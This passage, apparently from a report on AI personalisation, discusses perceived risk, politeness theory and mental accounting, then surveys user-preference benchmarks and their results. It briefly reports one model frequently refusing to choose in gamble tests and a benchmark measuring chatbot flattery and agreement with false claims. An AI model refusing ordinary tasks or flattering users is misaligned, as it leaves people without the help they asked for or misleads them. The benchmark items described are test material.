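The expected benefit and the perceived risk are the person's own estimates. The weight a is how much the benefit attracts them, b is how much they mind the risk, and c is a constant. Someone with a positive b avoids what they see as risky, and someone with a negative b is drawn to it. (The original equation adds the risk term, so b is negative there for most people.)

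The more common way to measure risk attitude can mislead because it looks only at behaviour and counts anyone who does risky things as risk-seeking. Weber and colleagues cite research in which entrepreneurs differed from other managers in being too optimistic about the risks, not in liking risk more.

In the main test of the model, 121 students rated 50 activities from five areas of life: finance, health and safety, recreation, ethics and social life. The activities included bungee jumping, cheating on an exam and disagreeing with a boss in front of coworkers. For each activity, the students rated from 1 to 5 how likely they were to do it, how risky it was and how much they would benefit. The researchers then fitted the equation to each student's answers separately.

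The researchers deliberately chose students who ranged from very cautious to very adventurous, yet 107 of the 116 in this analysis were significantly less willing to do things they considered riskier. For the other nine, perceived risk did not reliably predict willingness. The adventurous students mostly saw less risk, or more benefit, in the things they were willing to do. In every area except social life, men were more willing than women to take risks, and they perceived less risk and more benefit. The weights a and b did not differ significantly by sex.

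Weber and colleagues conclude that people differ far more in the risks and benefits they perceive than in their attitude to perceived risk (b), but they don't quantify how much each contributes. Attitudes also varied by area, with an average b of 0.28 for financial activities and 0.11 for social ones. Students who minded risk more than others in one area did not reliably do so in another, although ten activities per area give only a rough estimate of each student's b.

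The study is also correlational. Students who expected more benefit from an activity tended to see less risk in it (average correlation −0.46), although larger benefits usually come with larger risks. Some students may have liked the idea of bungee jumping and rated its risks and benefits to match. Their perceived risk would then be partly a result of their willingness to jump, rather than a cause of it.

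### Two users and one loan

Suppose Lena and Omar each have a friend who asks to borrow a month's income. Both have the study's average weights for financial activities: a = 0.20, b = 0.28 and c = 2.92. They expect the same benefit from helping, but Omar is much less confident that he will be repaid.

| User | Expected benefit | Perceived risk | Willingness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lena | 4 | 2 | 0.80 − 0.56 + 2.92 = 3.16 |
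| Omar | 4 | 5 | 0.80 − 1.40 + 2.92 = 2.32 |

On this scale 3 means "not sure", so Lena leans towards lending the money and Omar leans against it. They mind risk equally.

An agent that assumes Omar sees the same risk as Lena can explain his answer only by a stronger dislike of risk. It has to set his b at 0.70, two and a half times the true value. That value fits his answer about the loan exactly, but it gives the wrong prediction for government bonds, which he rates 3 for benefit and 1 for risk. His willingness to buy them is 0.60 − 0.28 + 2.92 = 3.24, so he leans towards buying. The agent calculates 0.60 − 0.70 + 2.92 = 2.82 and leaves the bonds out of its suggestions. Alice's observer made a similar mistake when it mistook her ignorance of the unlocked buildings for a love of fast food.

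### Differences between countries and over time

Weber and Hsee (1998), in *Cross-cultural Differences in Risk Perception*, asked students in the United States, China, Germany and Poland to state the most they would pay for each of 12 risky investments and to rate how risky each one was from 0 to 100. The investments were worth $682 on average. Chinese students offered $487 and American students $320, so by the usual measure the Americans were more risk-averse. But the Americans saw more risk, with an average rating of 52.2 compared with 41.9 for the Chinese students. Each student's own risk ratings helped predict their prices better than a standard statistical measure of risk did, explaining 38% of the variation instead of 28%.

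The share of students who were averse to perceived risk did not differ significantly between countries. The average weight on risk ranged from 0.66 in China to 1.59 in the United States, but this difference fell just short of statistical significance, so attitudes to risk may still differ between countries.

Weber and Hsee suggest that Chinese students saw less risk because their families would help them after a large loss. If so, the investments really were less risky for them, and an agent would be wrong to correct their estimates. The order of the four countries fits this explanation, but four countries are too few to establish it.

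Perceived risk can also change quickly. In *Who takes Risks When and Why*, Weber, Weber and Nosić (2013) surveyed customers of a British online broker every three months from September 2008, just as the financial crisis worsened. The customers divided an imaginary £100,000 between the stock market and a safe investment that paid 4%. The average share in stocks fell from 56.0% to 52.8%, then to 46.5%, and then rose to 53.5%. Their self-reported attitude to risk stayed about the same on average, while their expectations of risk and return changed.

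The researchers therefore advise asking investors often about their expectations, but see no need to keep asking about their attitude. The customers' ratings, from "not at all risky" to "extremely risky", also predicted their choices far better than their numerical forecasts did. An agent might learn more by asking how risky something seems than by asking for a percentage.

### The risk attitudes of language models

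An agent that knows little about its user will act on its language model's attitude to risk. Sun, Min and colleagues (2026), in *Some Large Language Models Exhibit Consistent Risk Attitudes*, measured the risk attitudes of six models and 100 people in three tasks: flying a drone in uncertain wind, judging how urgently patients need care, and investing money. They compared each participant's rating of the risk, from 0 to 100, with how cautiously the participant acted, so they could distinguish a model that misjudges a risk from one that recognizes and accepts it.

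The models' attitudes covered only a narrow part of the human range, so unusually cautious or bold users may find that no model's default suits them. Five of the six models kept the same order of boldness in all three tasks, but Grok 4 was the boldest in the drone task and the most cautious in the other two. Participants in the drone task rated the danger only after the flight, so a bad flight may have raised their ratings.

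*Benchmarking AI risk behaviors* (Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models on gambles with stated odds, such as a choice between a certain amount and an even chance of 20 tokens or nothing. Most of the latest models were close to risk-neutral, which means choosing the option with the higher average payoff. GPT-5.6 Sol often ignored what the payoffs were and treated each choice as a calculation. Claude Opus 5 was more cautious and more sensitive to context, and Opus 5.5 frequently refused to choose.

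A risk-neutral agent would be a poor match for a user who gladly pays extra for a refundable ticket. Mikaelson and colleagues also point out that a person may take a small certain sum over a small chance of a fortune either because they dislike the uncertainty or because they have no use for a fortune.

*Can Large Language Models Capture Human Risk Preferences?* (Song, Liu and colleagues, 2025) had two language models simulate people's answers to a survey rather than choose for themselves. The simulated answers were more risk-averse than the real ones. For respondents in Nanjing and Hong Kong, the simulations were less accurate in Chinese than in English.

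### Rudeness

Politeness theory, which the linguists Penelope Brown and Stephen Levinson set out in its best-known form in 1987, offers a similar account of rudeness. It starts from "face", a person's public self-image. Requests, criticisms and refusals threaten face, and the theory adds up three things to say how serious the threat is:

W = D + P + R

D is the social distance between the speaker and the listener, P is the listener's power over the speaker, and R is how much of an imposition the act is in their culture. Brown and Levinson meant all three to reflect how the participants see them, not how an outsider would measure them.

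Suppose Ana rates distance, power and imposition from 1 to 5 for a message declining the retirement dinner. She might give distance a 2, because she and her former supervisor worked together for years, and power a 3, because she still defers to her old boss. She gives imposition a 5, because she thinks a refusal would hurt. Her total is 10. An agent that considers the dinner casual might also give distance a 2, but give power a 1, because the supervisor no longer has authority over her, and imposition a 2, for a total of 5.

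The total affects the wording. *Language as Trait, Politeness as Strategy* (2026) lists the theory's four strategies, which for this message might look like this:

- **Bald on record**, or direct: "I can't come on Thursday."
- **Positive politeness**, which affirms the listener: "You were the best boss I ever had. I can't come on Thursday, but let me take you to lunch."
- **Negative politeness**, which reduces the imposition: "I'm so sorry, but I'm afraid I may not be able to make it."
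- **Off record**, or indirect: "Thursdays are very difficult at the moment."

With a total of 5, the agent might well send the first refusal, but with a total of 10, Ana would choose a gentler one or not refuse at all, which the theory also allows when the threat is serious enough. More polite wording would not have prevented the agent's mistake, because any refusal is wrong if Ana would have gone.

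W covers only how rude an act seems, but people also differ in how much they mind being rude. A dinner guest who knows it is rude to take the largest piece of cake and takes it anyway has judged the rudeness correctly, so an agent that explained the rule would not change what the guest does.

### Is politeness the same everywhere?

Lim writes in *Brown and Levinson's Politeness Framework and Studies on Politeness in the 1990s* that most criticism of Brown and Levinson concerns their claim that the theory holds in all cultures. Japanese is a common example. A speaker has to choose between plain and polite verb forms according to the listener, even when remarking that today is Saturday, which imposes on nobody. This kind of politeness has more to do with recognising one's place than with softening a threat.

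Brown and Levinson reply that the principles are largely universal but cultures apply them differently. Two cultures may both weigh distance, power and imposition but disagree about whether turning down a dinner is serious. This answers the objection that people in different countries find different things rude. It is less convincing for the remark about Saturday, where there is little threat to weigh. The reply also makes the theory harder to test, because a researcher who can choose new values for each culture can fit almost any result. For an agent, the formula is more useful as a list of things to find out about a relationship than as a way to calculate the right wording.

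### How language models choose polite words

In *Comparing human and LLM politeness strategies in free production*, Zhao and Hawkins (2025) asked 156 people and three language models to give feedback on performances such as a presentation. Each scenario gave the speaker's true opinion, from zero to three hearts, and most also specified whether the speaker wanted to be informative, kind or both. Another 156 people then compared the answers and preferred the models' in 66% of trials.

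Nevertheless, people hedged less and were more direct when the feedback was good, while the models kept hedging and being indirect. Zhao and Hawkins worry that listeners may mistake hedged praise for polite disappointment. If Ana's agent accepted the dinner with "I would be happy to attend, if that is still convenient", her supervisor might think she was coming reluctantly.

The 66% also does not show that the models wrote what a particular person would have written. The judges were strangers who had not received the feedback, and Zhao and Hawkins suspect that some picked whichever answer sounded nicer. The 2024 models were also told the speaker's opinion and usually the goal. Ana's agent has to work out how serious she expects a refusal to be, which she has probably never put into words.

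### Cost

People can count equal amounts of money or time as different costs. In a 1981 experiment, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked people to imagine arriving at a theatre to see a play. One group imagined discovering that they had lost a $10 bill, and 88% said they would still pay $10 for a ticket. The other group imagined that they had already bought a $10 ticket and lost it, and only 46% said they would buy another.

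Everyone was $10 poorer and faced the same $10 price. Tversky and Kahneman explain the difference by proposing that people keep separate mental accounts. A second ticket goes into the same account as the first, so the play now seems to cost $20, while the lost bill is not counted toward the play. On this view, the people who lost a ticket saw a higher price but were no more reluctant to spend money than those who lost a bill.

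Where money came from can also affect how much risk a person takes with it. Weber, Weber and Nosić describe research in which people took more risks after winning than after losing, as if they were playing with the casino's money. Later experiments found the same pattern in choices presented as lotteries, but the opposite in choices presented as investments. An agent that has watched its user bet freely with winnings therefore has little evidence of how the user would invest their savings.

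People also differ in how much they mind spending the same amount of money or time. Two users may agree that a repair costs $200, but one can easily afford it while the other would have to skip a bill. Two passengers can agree that a train takes an hour longer than a flight, but only one objects, because the other likes to read on trains.

### What "cautious" leaves out

Suppose an agent has a note that its user is cautious, and finds a cheap flight with a 50-minute connection. The note isn't enough to decide whether to book it. A cautious user who knows the airport and expects to reach the gate in ten minutes may want the cheap flight. Another, equally cautious, may remember missing a connection there and gladly pay more for a later one. Notes such as "frugal" or "polite" are incomplete in the same way, because they don't record what the user considers expensive or rude.

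The agent may also have misread why Omar acted as he did. If it wrote "cautious" after he refused to lend a friend money, it may have recorded his opinion of that friend as a general trait. A more useful note would include what he refused, how risky he thought it was, and what he expected to gain.

The agent can know how the user sees a risk without having to agree, as with a driver who overlooks ice. If only 2% of passengers miss the connection and the user thinks half do, the agent could mention the 2% and ask whether the connection still seems too tight. The user may know something the agent doesn't, such as having a bad knee that makes a ten-minute walk take twenty-five.

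## What personalisation benchmarks test

A note about a user, such as "cautious" or "books the cheapest fare", helps only if the agent can apply it to the next request. Researchers test this with benchmarks, which give every system the same tasks and score the responses by the same rule. A personalisation benchmark consists of information about a user (a written profile, or a history of conversations or actions), a new request, a standard for judging the response, and a score. The standard may be a reference answer or a second language model that acts as judge.

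### One item from start to finish

One item in *CUPID* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2025) concerns a researcher who uses a chatbot to improve a paper. After disagreements with a collaborator, Dr. Chen, the researcher wants drafts for Dr. Chen to focus on classical methods. Another collaborator, Dr. Park, favours computational methods, so drafts for Dr. Park should emphasise them.

A language model generated the fictional researcher, eight features of the researcher's life (such as colleagues, places and tools), and a preference tied to each. Two language models then generated each conversation, one playing the researcher and the other the chatbot. The simulated researcher opened with a request that named the collaborator, scored each reply from 1 to 10 against the hidden preference, and hinted at what was wrong until a reply earned a 10. Human annotators checked that the conversations revealed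 the preference, and Kim and colleagues revised about 9% of the items by hand.

The model under test reads eight such conversations and a new request that mentions Dr. Chen, and has to state what the researcher will want this time. GPT-4o then splits both the reference preference and the model's answer into separate points. Each point earns 1 if the other text covers it fully, 0.5 if partly, and 0 otherwise.

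Suppose the reference has two points, "focus on classical methods" and "don't present computational methods as better", and the model answers "focus on classical methods and keep the sentences short". Precision is the average for the model's own points. The first earns 1 and the second 0, so precision is 0.5. Recall is the average for the reference points. If the first earns 1 and the second 0.5, recall is 0.75. The usual way to combine the two is the F1 score:

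F1 = 2 × 0.5 × 0.75 / (0.5 + 0.75) = 0.6

In a second version of the task, the model writes the text itself, and GPT-4o rates from 1 to 10 how well the text satisfies the preference.

### Recalling facts

Many benchmarks for an assistant's memory test only the recall of facts. LoCoMo (2024) uses long conversations between two named speakers. *LycheeMemory V2* (2026) counts 1,986 questions about them, of which researchers normally use 1,540. *Is Complex Agentic Memory Always Needed?* (2026) reprints the instructions for the judge, which give the example of someone asking what they got on their last trip to Hawaii, with a shell necklace as the reference answer. The judge is told to be generous and accept any answer that "touches on the same topic".

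*LongMemEval* (2024) tests five abilities: extracting a fact, combining information from several conversations, reasoning about dates, noticing that a fact has changed, and declining to answer when the history doesn't contain the answer. LoCoMo and LongMemEval are both small. *Eywa* (2026) reports ten conversations for LoCoMo and 500 questions for the version of LongMemEval it uses.

Systems now do well on such questions. Four commercial memory providers report accuracies of roughly 70% to 93%, according to *Beyond Recall* (Gulaya, 2026). The top of that range may be close to the limit of what LoCoMo can measure. For *LazyMem* (2026), experts checked 314 LoCoMo questions and found that 19 of the reference answers (6%) were wrong.

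Gulaya, who has developed a rival way of describing users to a model, argues that recall is different from interpretation. An owner might regard the same shell necklace as a treasured gift or as clutter, and an agent helping to clear out a house would need to know which.

These tests also score answers, while an agent has to act. An agent might correctly answer that its user has moved house and still send a parcel to the old address. *When Does Memory Help?* (2026) draws this distinction and proposes checking the state of a simulated world after the agent finishes. *LongMemEval-V2* (2026) concerns agents, but its 451 questions test what a web agent has learned from earlier work, not what it knows about a user.

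### Past outputs and preferences

LaMP, also from 2024, compares a model's output with what the user produced. *PersonaMem-v2* (Jiang, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) describes it as seven classification and generation tasks, such as tagging films and writing headlines. In the headline task, the model sees a journalist's earlier headlines and writes one for a new article. It scores higher the more closely its words match the journalist's own headline for that article.

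A headline reveals something about construal, since it shows what the journalist thought was important in the story. But the score also depends on style. A model can score higher by copying the journalist's favourite phrases, and it can lose points for different wording even when it chooses the right angle.

Other benchmarks start from a preference and check whether the model follows it. Kim and colleagues give "I cannot eat spicy food" as an example of the preferences these tests use. *Do LLMs Recognize Your Preferences?* (2025) introduced PrefEval, which has 1,000 pairs of a preference and a later question, with each preference in three forms. Up to 100,000 tokens (words or parts of words) of unrelated conversation separate the preference from the question. The model either writes an answer or picks one of four options.

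The first version of PersonaMem, from 2025, consisted of more than 180 simulated histories and dealt mainly with preferences users state outright. In the second, 1,000 invented users reveal their preferences while doing something else, such as asking for help polishing an email that mentions what they like to eat. In December 2025, OpenAI's models answered 37% to 48% of the second version's questions correctly, compared with the 25% expected from guessing among the four options. They did better when a preference fitted a stereotype about the user's group (48.9%) than when it went against one (33.0%), which suggests they were partly guessing from demographics.

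Models tested on that version seem to have had much more trouble telling whose preference a passage expressed than finding the passage in a long history. Accuracy did not improve significantly when Jiang and colleagues removed irrelevant conversations and cut the history from 128,000 tokens to 32,000. The models identified users' own preferences 42.1% of the time, but only 17.5% of the time when they had to distinguish them from someone else's, for example because the user had pasted in a message that another person wrote. Making this distinction requires understanding what the user was doing at the time, so the test covers a small part of interpretation.

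The newest scores in the series come from *PersonaMem-v3* (Jiang, Yuan and colleagues, August 2026), which simulates 200 people's activity on social media, in chatbots and in a calendar, based on more than a million real interactions with posts. The best of eight set-ups, Claude Opus 4.8 working through the Claude Code agent, scored 53.7% overall. Top scores on individual tasks were 77.5% for following an instruction to show more or less of a topic, 24.2% for recommending posts that suit a motive the user has never stated, and 12.5% for warning users about a likely mistake. In one such case, the user asks about trains to Newark in New Jersey, but the calendar shows a flight from JFK airport in New York.

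The underlying dataset contains real interactions, but to protect privacy it pools the histories of about ten people with similar interests and draws each simulated user from the pool. Nobody can therefore say how "the user" saw a particular post. Nearly 64% of the events are posts that someone skipped, and as Jiang and colleagues point out, a skip can mean dislike, distraction or fast scrolling. They count skips as evidence only when many similar ones occur close together.

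This version also tests whether a model can leave personal details out. Two other benchmarks, BenchPreS and PairPref, focus on whether a model should use a known preference at all.

### Preferences that depend on context

CUPID has 756 items like the one about Dr. Chen. A third include an earlier conversation in which the user wanted the opposite in another context. In another third, the user's preference in the same context has changed. Kim and colleagues tested ten models from 2025 or earlier, so the scores are dated. The best model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had an average precision of 49.1%, a recall of 64.6% and an F1 score of 55.8%. When it received only the conversations with the same preference as the new request, its F1 score rose to 76.3%.

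In 86% of the 50 very poor answers from DeepSeek-R1 that the researchers inspected, the model gave a preference that belonged to a different context. Writing a suitable text was much easier. Given the correct preference, nine of the ten models scored at least 8.6 out of 10 for their texts.

*Beyond Static Profiles* (Gao, Huang et al., 2026) presents a larger dataset, S2Pref, with 10,000 invented users. Each has five stable preferences and five that switch between two contexts. One user, Lin Wei, likes adventurous outings with friends and safer ones with family. In one task, the request states the context. The best model, GLM-4.6-Thinking, scored 4.13 out of 5 on this task when it had all the user's conversations about switching preferences, relevant or not.

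In another task, the request doesn't specify the context, and the ideal response is to ask which one applies. GLM's score fell to 3.03, and it asked in only 7% of cases. All five large models usually recommended something that suited one context without mentioning the other.

The ranking of the models is less certain than these figures suggest, because GLM-4.6 also wrote the preferences and conversations and judged the answers. Gao and colleagues had Kimi-2.5 rejudge 1,000 answers, and its scores were within one point of GLM-4.6's about 90% of the time. On a five-point scale, GLM-4.6 could still have favoured itself slightly.

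### Learning the table without the labels

Lin Wei's preference amounts to a small table:

| Context | Preferred outing |
|---|---|
| With friends | Adventurous |
| With family | Safer |

If a request says that Lin Wei is going out with friends, a model only has to look up the preference recorded for that situation. Similarly, every conversation in CUPID opens with a request that names the collaborator, tool or place that matters, so a model could learn "Dr. Chen: classical, Dr. Park: computational" without understanding why the researcher treats the two differently.

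Everyday situations rarely come labelled. Suppose a cousin Lin Wei has climbed with for years suggests a weekend away. Lin Wei may think of this as an outing with a friend or as a family visit, and the table has opposite entries for the two. Ana's agent also had a correct table, but it looked up the retirement dinner in the wrong row.

Benchmarks with labelled contexts mostly measure preference error, one of the two kinds of error that Pitis and colleagues distinguish. They hardly test whether a model can infer the context from the situation.

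S2Pref's vague requests come closer, because they omit the label. The best response to them, however, is to ask for the label, so a high score would show that a model can detect that the label is missing, not that it could choose the label Lin Wei would. Asking is often sensible, but an agent that asks about every invitation leaves its user with much of the work.

A low score on these benchmarks is still informative, because a model that confuses Dr. Chen's row with Dr. Park's is unlikely to cope with unlabelled situations. In 2025 even the best models often made that mistake. A high score, however, is hard to interpret. A benchmark could test the missing step by including two users who have the same table but label the same event differently, such as Ana and the colleague who regards the retirement dinner as optional. Each user's own label would be the reference. The users would have to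 be real people, because a label that a language model invents for a fictional user is only the model's reading of the event.

### Acting on preferences in software

Some benchmarks have the agent operate software instead of answering questions. *PrefIx* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studies how an agent behaves while it works, for example how often it stops for confirmation. It defines 31 preference settings, and a simulated user hints at one of them without stating it. Four language models then rate from 1 to 5 how well the agent's behaviour fits that preference.

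Across 283 samples for each model, the average rating was 3.28 when the agents received no extra material and 3.88, or 18.5% higher, when they received an earlier interaction and instructions to infer the user's preferences from it. Some of the gain may therefore come from being told to think about preferences. The four models that took the test also judged the results. Five volunteers rated 20 of the interactions, and their ratings of preference fit correlated with the models' ratings at 0.75.

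A user who wants to confirm every step gives the agent a simple rule. A user who wants to confirm only the important steps is harder to serve, because the agent has to know which steps that user considers important.

In *AdaptArena*, Shin, Lù and colleagues (2026) separate inferring a preference from completing a task. They had a language model play ten invented users on a shopping site, a forum and a map site, with instructions that stated a preference, such as driving. The 480 test tasks leave the preference out. If the user asks for the travel time between two places, the agent has to use screenshots of the user's past sessions to infer that they want the time by car. The preferences can be recovered from the recordings, since two people who looked at 60 recordings named the right preference 86% of the time on average.

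The results for Gemini-3-Pro, the most successful of six models, depended heavily on what it knew about the user:

| Information about the user | Tasks completed |
|---|---|
| None | 7.7% |
| Recordings of past sessions | 15.6% |
| The complete list of preferences | 68.3% |
| Only the preference the task requires | 82.9% |

A language model also judged whether each agent's behaviour fitted the user's preference. Depending on the model running the agent, the behaviour fitted in 22.5% to 29.8% of tasks, but the agents completed only 10.4% to 15.6%. The published percentages imply that Gemini-3-Pro matched the preference in 133 tasks and completed 63 of them. Of the 70 it failed, it did not stop properly in 31, got stuck in a loop in 19, and could not get a click or another action to work in 15. It also completed 12 tasks in which its behaviour did not match the preference, so completing a task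 doesn't prove that an agent has understood its user.

These 70 cases are failures of execution. Suppose an agent works out that its user likes products in alphabetical order, tries to sort the page, and keeps clicking an unresponsive button until it runs out of attempts. It has identified the right preference and applied it to the right situation, so knowing more about how the user sees the page would not help. Ana's agent had no technical trouble, but it sent a refusal that it should never have written. A benchmark that reports only whether tasks were completed would count both as the same kind of failure.

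Difficult websites may not explain all 70 failures, though. Gemini-3-Pro completed 83% of tasks when it was told the preference, but only 47% of those where it appeared to have inferred the preference correctly. The preferences it inferred may have been vaguer than the stated ones, or the judge may have accepted behaviour that only looked right.

### Synthetic and human data

Most of these benchmarks rely on invented users and on language models as judges. *Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization* (Zhang, Liu and August, 2026) tested how much this matters, using 550 conversations between real people and chatbots. It examined three stages of personalisation: extracting facts and preferences about a user, selecting those relevant to a new request, and writing a response that uses them.

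For the first stage, Llama-3.3-70B extracted 1,983 statements about 47 real users and 30 simulated ones, including ten each from CUPID and PrefEval. Three annotators each judged whether the conversations supported each statement. The share of statements they doubted or rejected was 22 percentage points higher for real users than for simulated ones. The most common reason for doubt was that the model had generalised too far, as when it concluded from one translation request that someone was learning French. It also sometimes mistook the content of a task for a fact about the user. When one person asked for a fictional cover letter, the model recorded that they had five years of marketing experience.

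Simulated conversations make a user's preference easier to identify because their writers include it for a model to find. A real user may want a translation for a holiday, a neighbour or a crossword, and often doesn't say which.

In the second stage, each annotator considered about 20% of the statements relevant to a new request, while the language models selected 40% to 60%. The models agreed with one another (0.60, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement) more than the annotators did (0.43), and much more than they agreed with the annotators (0.30). These results weaken the common defence of automatic judging that different models give similar scores, because models such as GLM and Kimi may simply share a standard that people don't.

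In the final stage, five models wrote responses using only the statements that most annotators had considered relevant. The annotators rated 54.6% of these personalised responses no better than generic ones. Language models that judged the same responses gave higher ratings, and the best judge's ratings had a correlation of only about 0.37 with the human ratings. Some of these judges rated responses higher for phrases such as "given your interest in machine learning", which had little effect on the human ratings.

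The human judgments are also limited, because the annotators agreed only moderately and none of them was the user in question. Zhang and colleagues took the new requests from a separate dataset and paired them with users who had never made them, so no one could say what they had meant by a request or whether the response suited them.

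## When a known preference should be set aside

Someone who loves spicy food may order a mild dish to share with a friend who can't tolerate spice, even though their own taste hasn't changed. Applicability is whether a preference that a person still holds should guide the action in the present situation. Over-application is when an agent acts on a known preference that it should set aside.

Here the agent already has the right preference and has to decide whether to use it at all, whereas in CUPID the model has to find the right preference for the context.

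An assistant can remember a preference correctly and still be wrong to act on it, because the stored note usually leaves out when the preference applies. Feng, Gan and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Personalized Memory Shape LLM Behavior?*, give the example of a user who asks for audio to fall asleep to. The assistant finds a note that the user likes music with a strong rhythm and recommends fast tracks. The note is on the right topic, but the user presumably likes such music for dancing or exercise. Whether a preference applies can also depend on who will read a message, how much money is available and how the user feels that day.

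### Formal letters in BenchPreS

In *BenchPreS*, Yoon, Hong and colleagues (2026) had ten language models write formal messages for ten invented users. Each user's profile has about 152 entries, including five writing preferences: a role (such as a comedian's perspective), a style, a tone, a marker such as emojis, and a nickname. Each of the 39 tasks pairs a recipient with a purpose, such as asking a bank loan officer for a personal loan.

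Human annotators decided which preferences suit each task. A language model then judged whether each message reflected each preference, which gives 10 × 39 × 5 = 1,950 judgments per set of messages. Yoon and colleagues calculate two rates from them:

misapplication rate = unsuitable preferences applied / all unsuitable preferences

appropriate application rate = suitable preferences applied / all suitable preferences

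A selective model would have a low misapplication rate and a high appropriate application rate. A model that always used every preference would score 100% on both, and one that ignored them all would score 0%. The table shows results for the four largest models with the standard prompt and with a selective prompt, which told them to include only preferences appropriate to the task and suppress the rest.

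| Model | Misapplied, standard | Rightly applied, standard | Misapplied, selective | Rightly applied, selective |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 86.48% | 88.69% | 12.80% | 84.87% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 61.15% | 87.63% | 40.68% | 84.84% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 52.99% | 87.93% | 14.04% | 84.75% |
| GPT-5.2 | 40.95% | 87.33% | 21.52% | 86.55% |

On average, 3.3 of a user's five preferences were unsuitable for a task. With the standard prompt, a typical message from Gemini 3 Pro therefore contained nearly three unsuitable preferences (0.8648 × 3.3 ≈ 2.9), and a typical message from GPT-5.2 contained between one and two. One message told a tenant screening company that the user's rental history looked as empty as "a salad bar at a donut convention". Another introduced the user to an insurance agent as Rambo.

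All ten models could list every one of the user's preferences when asked, so forgetting does not explain these results. Reasoning, in which a model writes out intermediate steps before it answers, didn't help by itself. It raised both rates in the two model families that Yoon and colleagues tested with and without it. In its written steps, one model treated a newsletter format, a sarcastic tone and the nickname "Joker" as requirements and ticked them off one by one.

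The standard prompt may have encouraged this. A model could take its statement that memories "should be considered in how a response should be constructed" as an instruction to use them. With the selective prompt, the reasoning version of one Qwen model did better than the version without reasoning, and Gemini 3 Pro went from the highest misapplication rate of the four to the lowest. Gemini could evidently recognize that most of these preferences were unsuitable, but it rarely set them aside until the prompt instructed it to.

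### RPEval and OP-Bench

Feng and colleagues built RPEval, a benchmark in which a model labels a preference as one to ignore, one that can support the answer, or one that must dominate it. If a user is ordering food, a taste for Sichuan cooking supports the answer, while being vegetarian dominates it. People correctly labelled 86% of the preferences that should be ignored. Four models, including GPT-5, correctly labelled 6% to 38% of them, even though they were prompted to judge whether each preference applied.

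*OP-Bench* (Hu, Long et al., 2026) tested chatbots on 1,700 questions, with and without a memory of the user. Adding a memory lowered scores by 26.2% to 61.1%. Some drop was inevitable, since a chatbot without a memory has nothing to over-apply. About half of the questions also test whether the chatbot repeats itself, and nearly a quarter test whether it flatters the user or agrees with false claims, so the total score doesn't measure applicability alone.

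The 100 "baiting" questions are more relevant. They resemble something in the user's history but don't call for a personal answer. GPT-4o-mini scored 99.6 out of 100 on them without a memory system and between 36.6 and 59.0 with one, depending on the system. Many of the memories it received were close in meaning to the question, so a filter that removed only off-topic memories would have kept them.

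### One preference in two situations

A model can do well on a test of restraint by ignoring its user completely. *PairPref* (Lu, Wu and Zhang, 2026) rules this out by testing the same preference and request in two situations. In one pair, the user thinks only mouth-numbingly hot food is worth ordering, and asks what to order at a noodle place. In the first situation, the user isn't sharing a bowl with anyone. In the second, the user is sharing one with someone who has been hiccuping since trying the table sauce. The text never says that the companion can't take spice, so the model has to infer it.

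PairPref has 1,227 such pairs, built around 45 preferences. The situations differ in the people present, the occasion, the time available, who will benefit, the user's role, the resources available, or the user's physical or emotional state. GPT-5.5 wrote the pairs, and another language model checked them.

In the selection test, the model chooses from the same four replies in both situations. One follows the preference, two set it aside, and one is off topic. In free generation, the model writes an answer, and DeepSeek V4 Flash judges whether it uses the preference and whether it fits the situation. In both tests, a pair counts as a success only if the model gets both situations right. Lu and colleagues exclude written answers that hedge by giving advice for both situations.

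| Model | Success in selection | Success in writing | Preference used in both written answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.4% | 9.3% | 88.7% |
| Kimi K3 | 59.5% | 10.6% | 83.6% |
| GLM-5.3 | 58.4% | 5.7% | 90.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 57.9% | 17.9% | 71.0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 57.9% | 18.3% | 75.1% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 55.2% | 13.5% | 81.3% |
| Qwen 3.8 Max | 54.1% | 12.7% | 81.2% |
| Grok 4.6 | 23.6% | 3.6% | 92.0% |

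The two success rates follow different scoring rules, so they can't be compared exactly. But Lu and colleagues also compared the two tests on the same pairs. Claude Opus 5 selected the right replies in both situations for 719 of the pairs with usable written answers. For 641 of these (89%), it then used the preference in both written answers.

Supplying five memories instead of 16 didn't consistently improve selection. A stricter prompt, which explained that a preference can be true without being applicable, raised GPT-6 Astra's success rate on writing from 17.9% to 26.8% but slightly lowered Kimi K3's and DeepSeek V4 Pro's. The prompt that worked well for Gemini 3 Pro in BenchPreS only had to keep jokes and emojis out of formal letters. In PairPref, the preference concerns what to recommend, and the reason to set it aside may be indirect, such as a companion's hiccups.

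### The coffee at the market hall

One of PairPref's users drinks only hand-poured, single-origin coffee and rules out instant and chain coffee. The user is sitting at a market hall counter with a free afternoon and asks what to order. The user's prepaid wristband has enough credit for anything the counter can make in one situation, but only enough for the self-serve urn in the other.

Claude Opus 5 selected the expected replies: an Ethiopian pour-over when the user had full credit, and the house drip coffee when the user had little. When it wrote its own answers, it again recommended a pour-over in the first situation. In the second, it told the user to skip the urn, spend the credit on something like a pastry, and walk to another shop that pours coffee by hand. The judge decided that this answer used the preference and did not fit the situation, so the pair counted as a failure.

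Opus 5 clearly took into account that the user could afford only the urn, since it advised the user on what else to do with the credit. It differed from the benchmark on whether bad coffee was better than none. The benchmark's answer suits someone who would like a hot drink and is fussy about coffee when they can afford better. But a coffee enthusiast might prefer to go without, and according to the stored preference, this user drinks *only* hand-poured coffee. The scenario doesn't include enough information to tell which kind of person the user is.

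This is a single example, and such a defence is weaker for other pairs. Few people would want to order mouth-numbing noodles for a companion who is already suffering from the sauce.

### Misreading the situation or failing to act on it

An agent that recommends extra chillies for the shared bowl may not have inferred what the hiccups mean, or it may have inferred this and recommended the chillies anyway. A better model of how the user sees the dinner could correct a misreading, but would do little for an agent that already has the right reading and doesn't use it.

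The gap between selection and writing suggests that models often fail to use what they can recognise. *The Culture Within* (2026) found a similar gap for cultural norms. When three models chose the documented behaviour from a list, their free-form answers to the same question matched it only 65% to 81% of the time.

Selection also makes the task easier, though, because a list that includes a mild noodle soup shows the model that mild soup is an option. Even when Lu and colleagues withheld the memories, five models picked the preference-following reply in 30% to 40% of the situations that called for it and only 2% to 3% of the others. Some of the success in selection therefore comes from matching replies to situations, without any judgment about a known preference.

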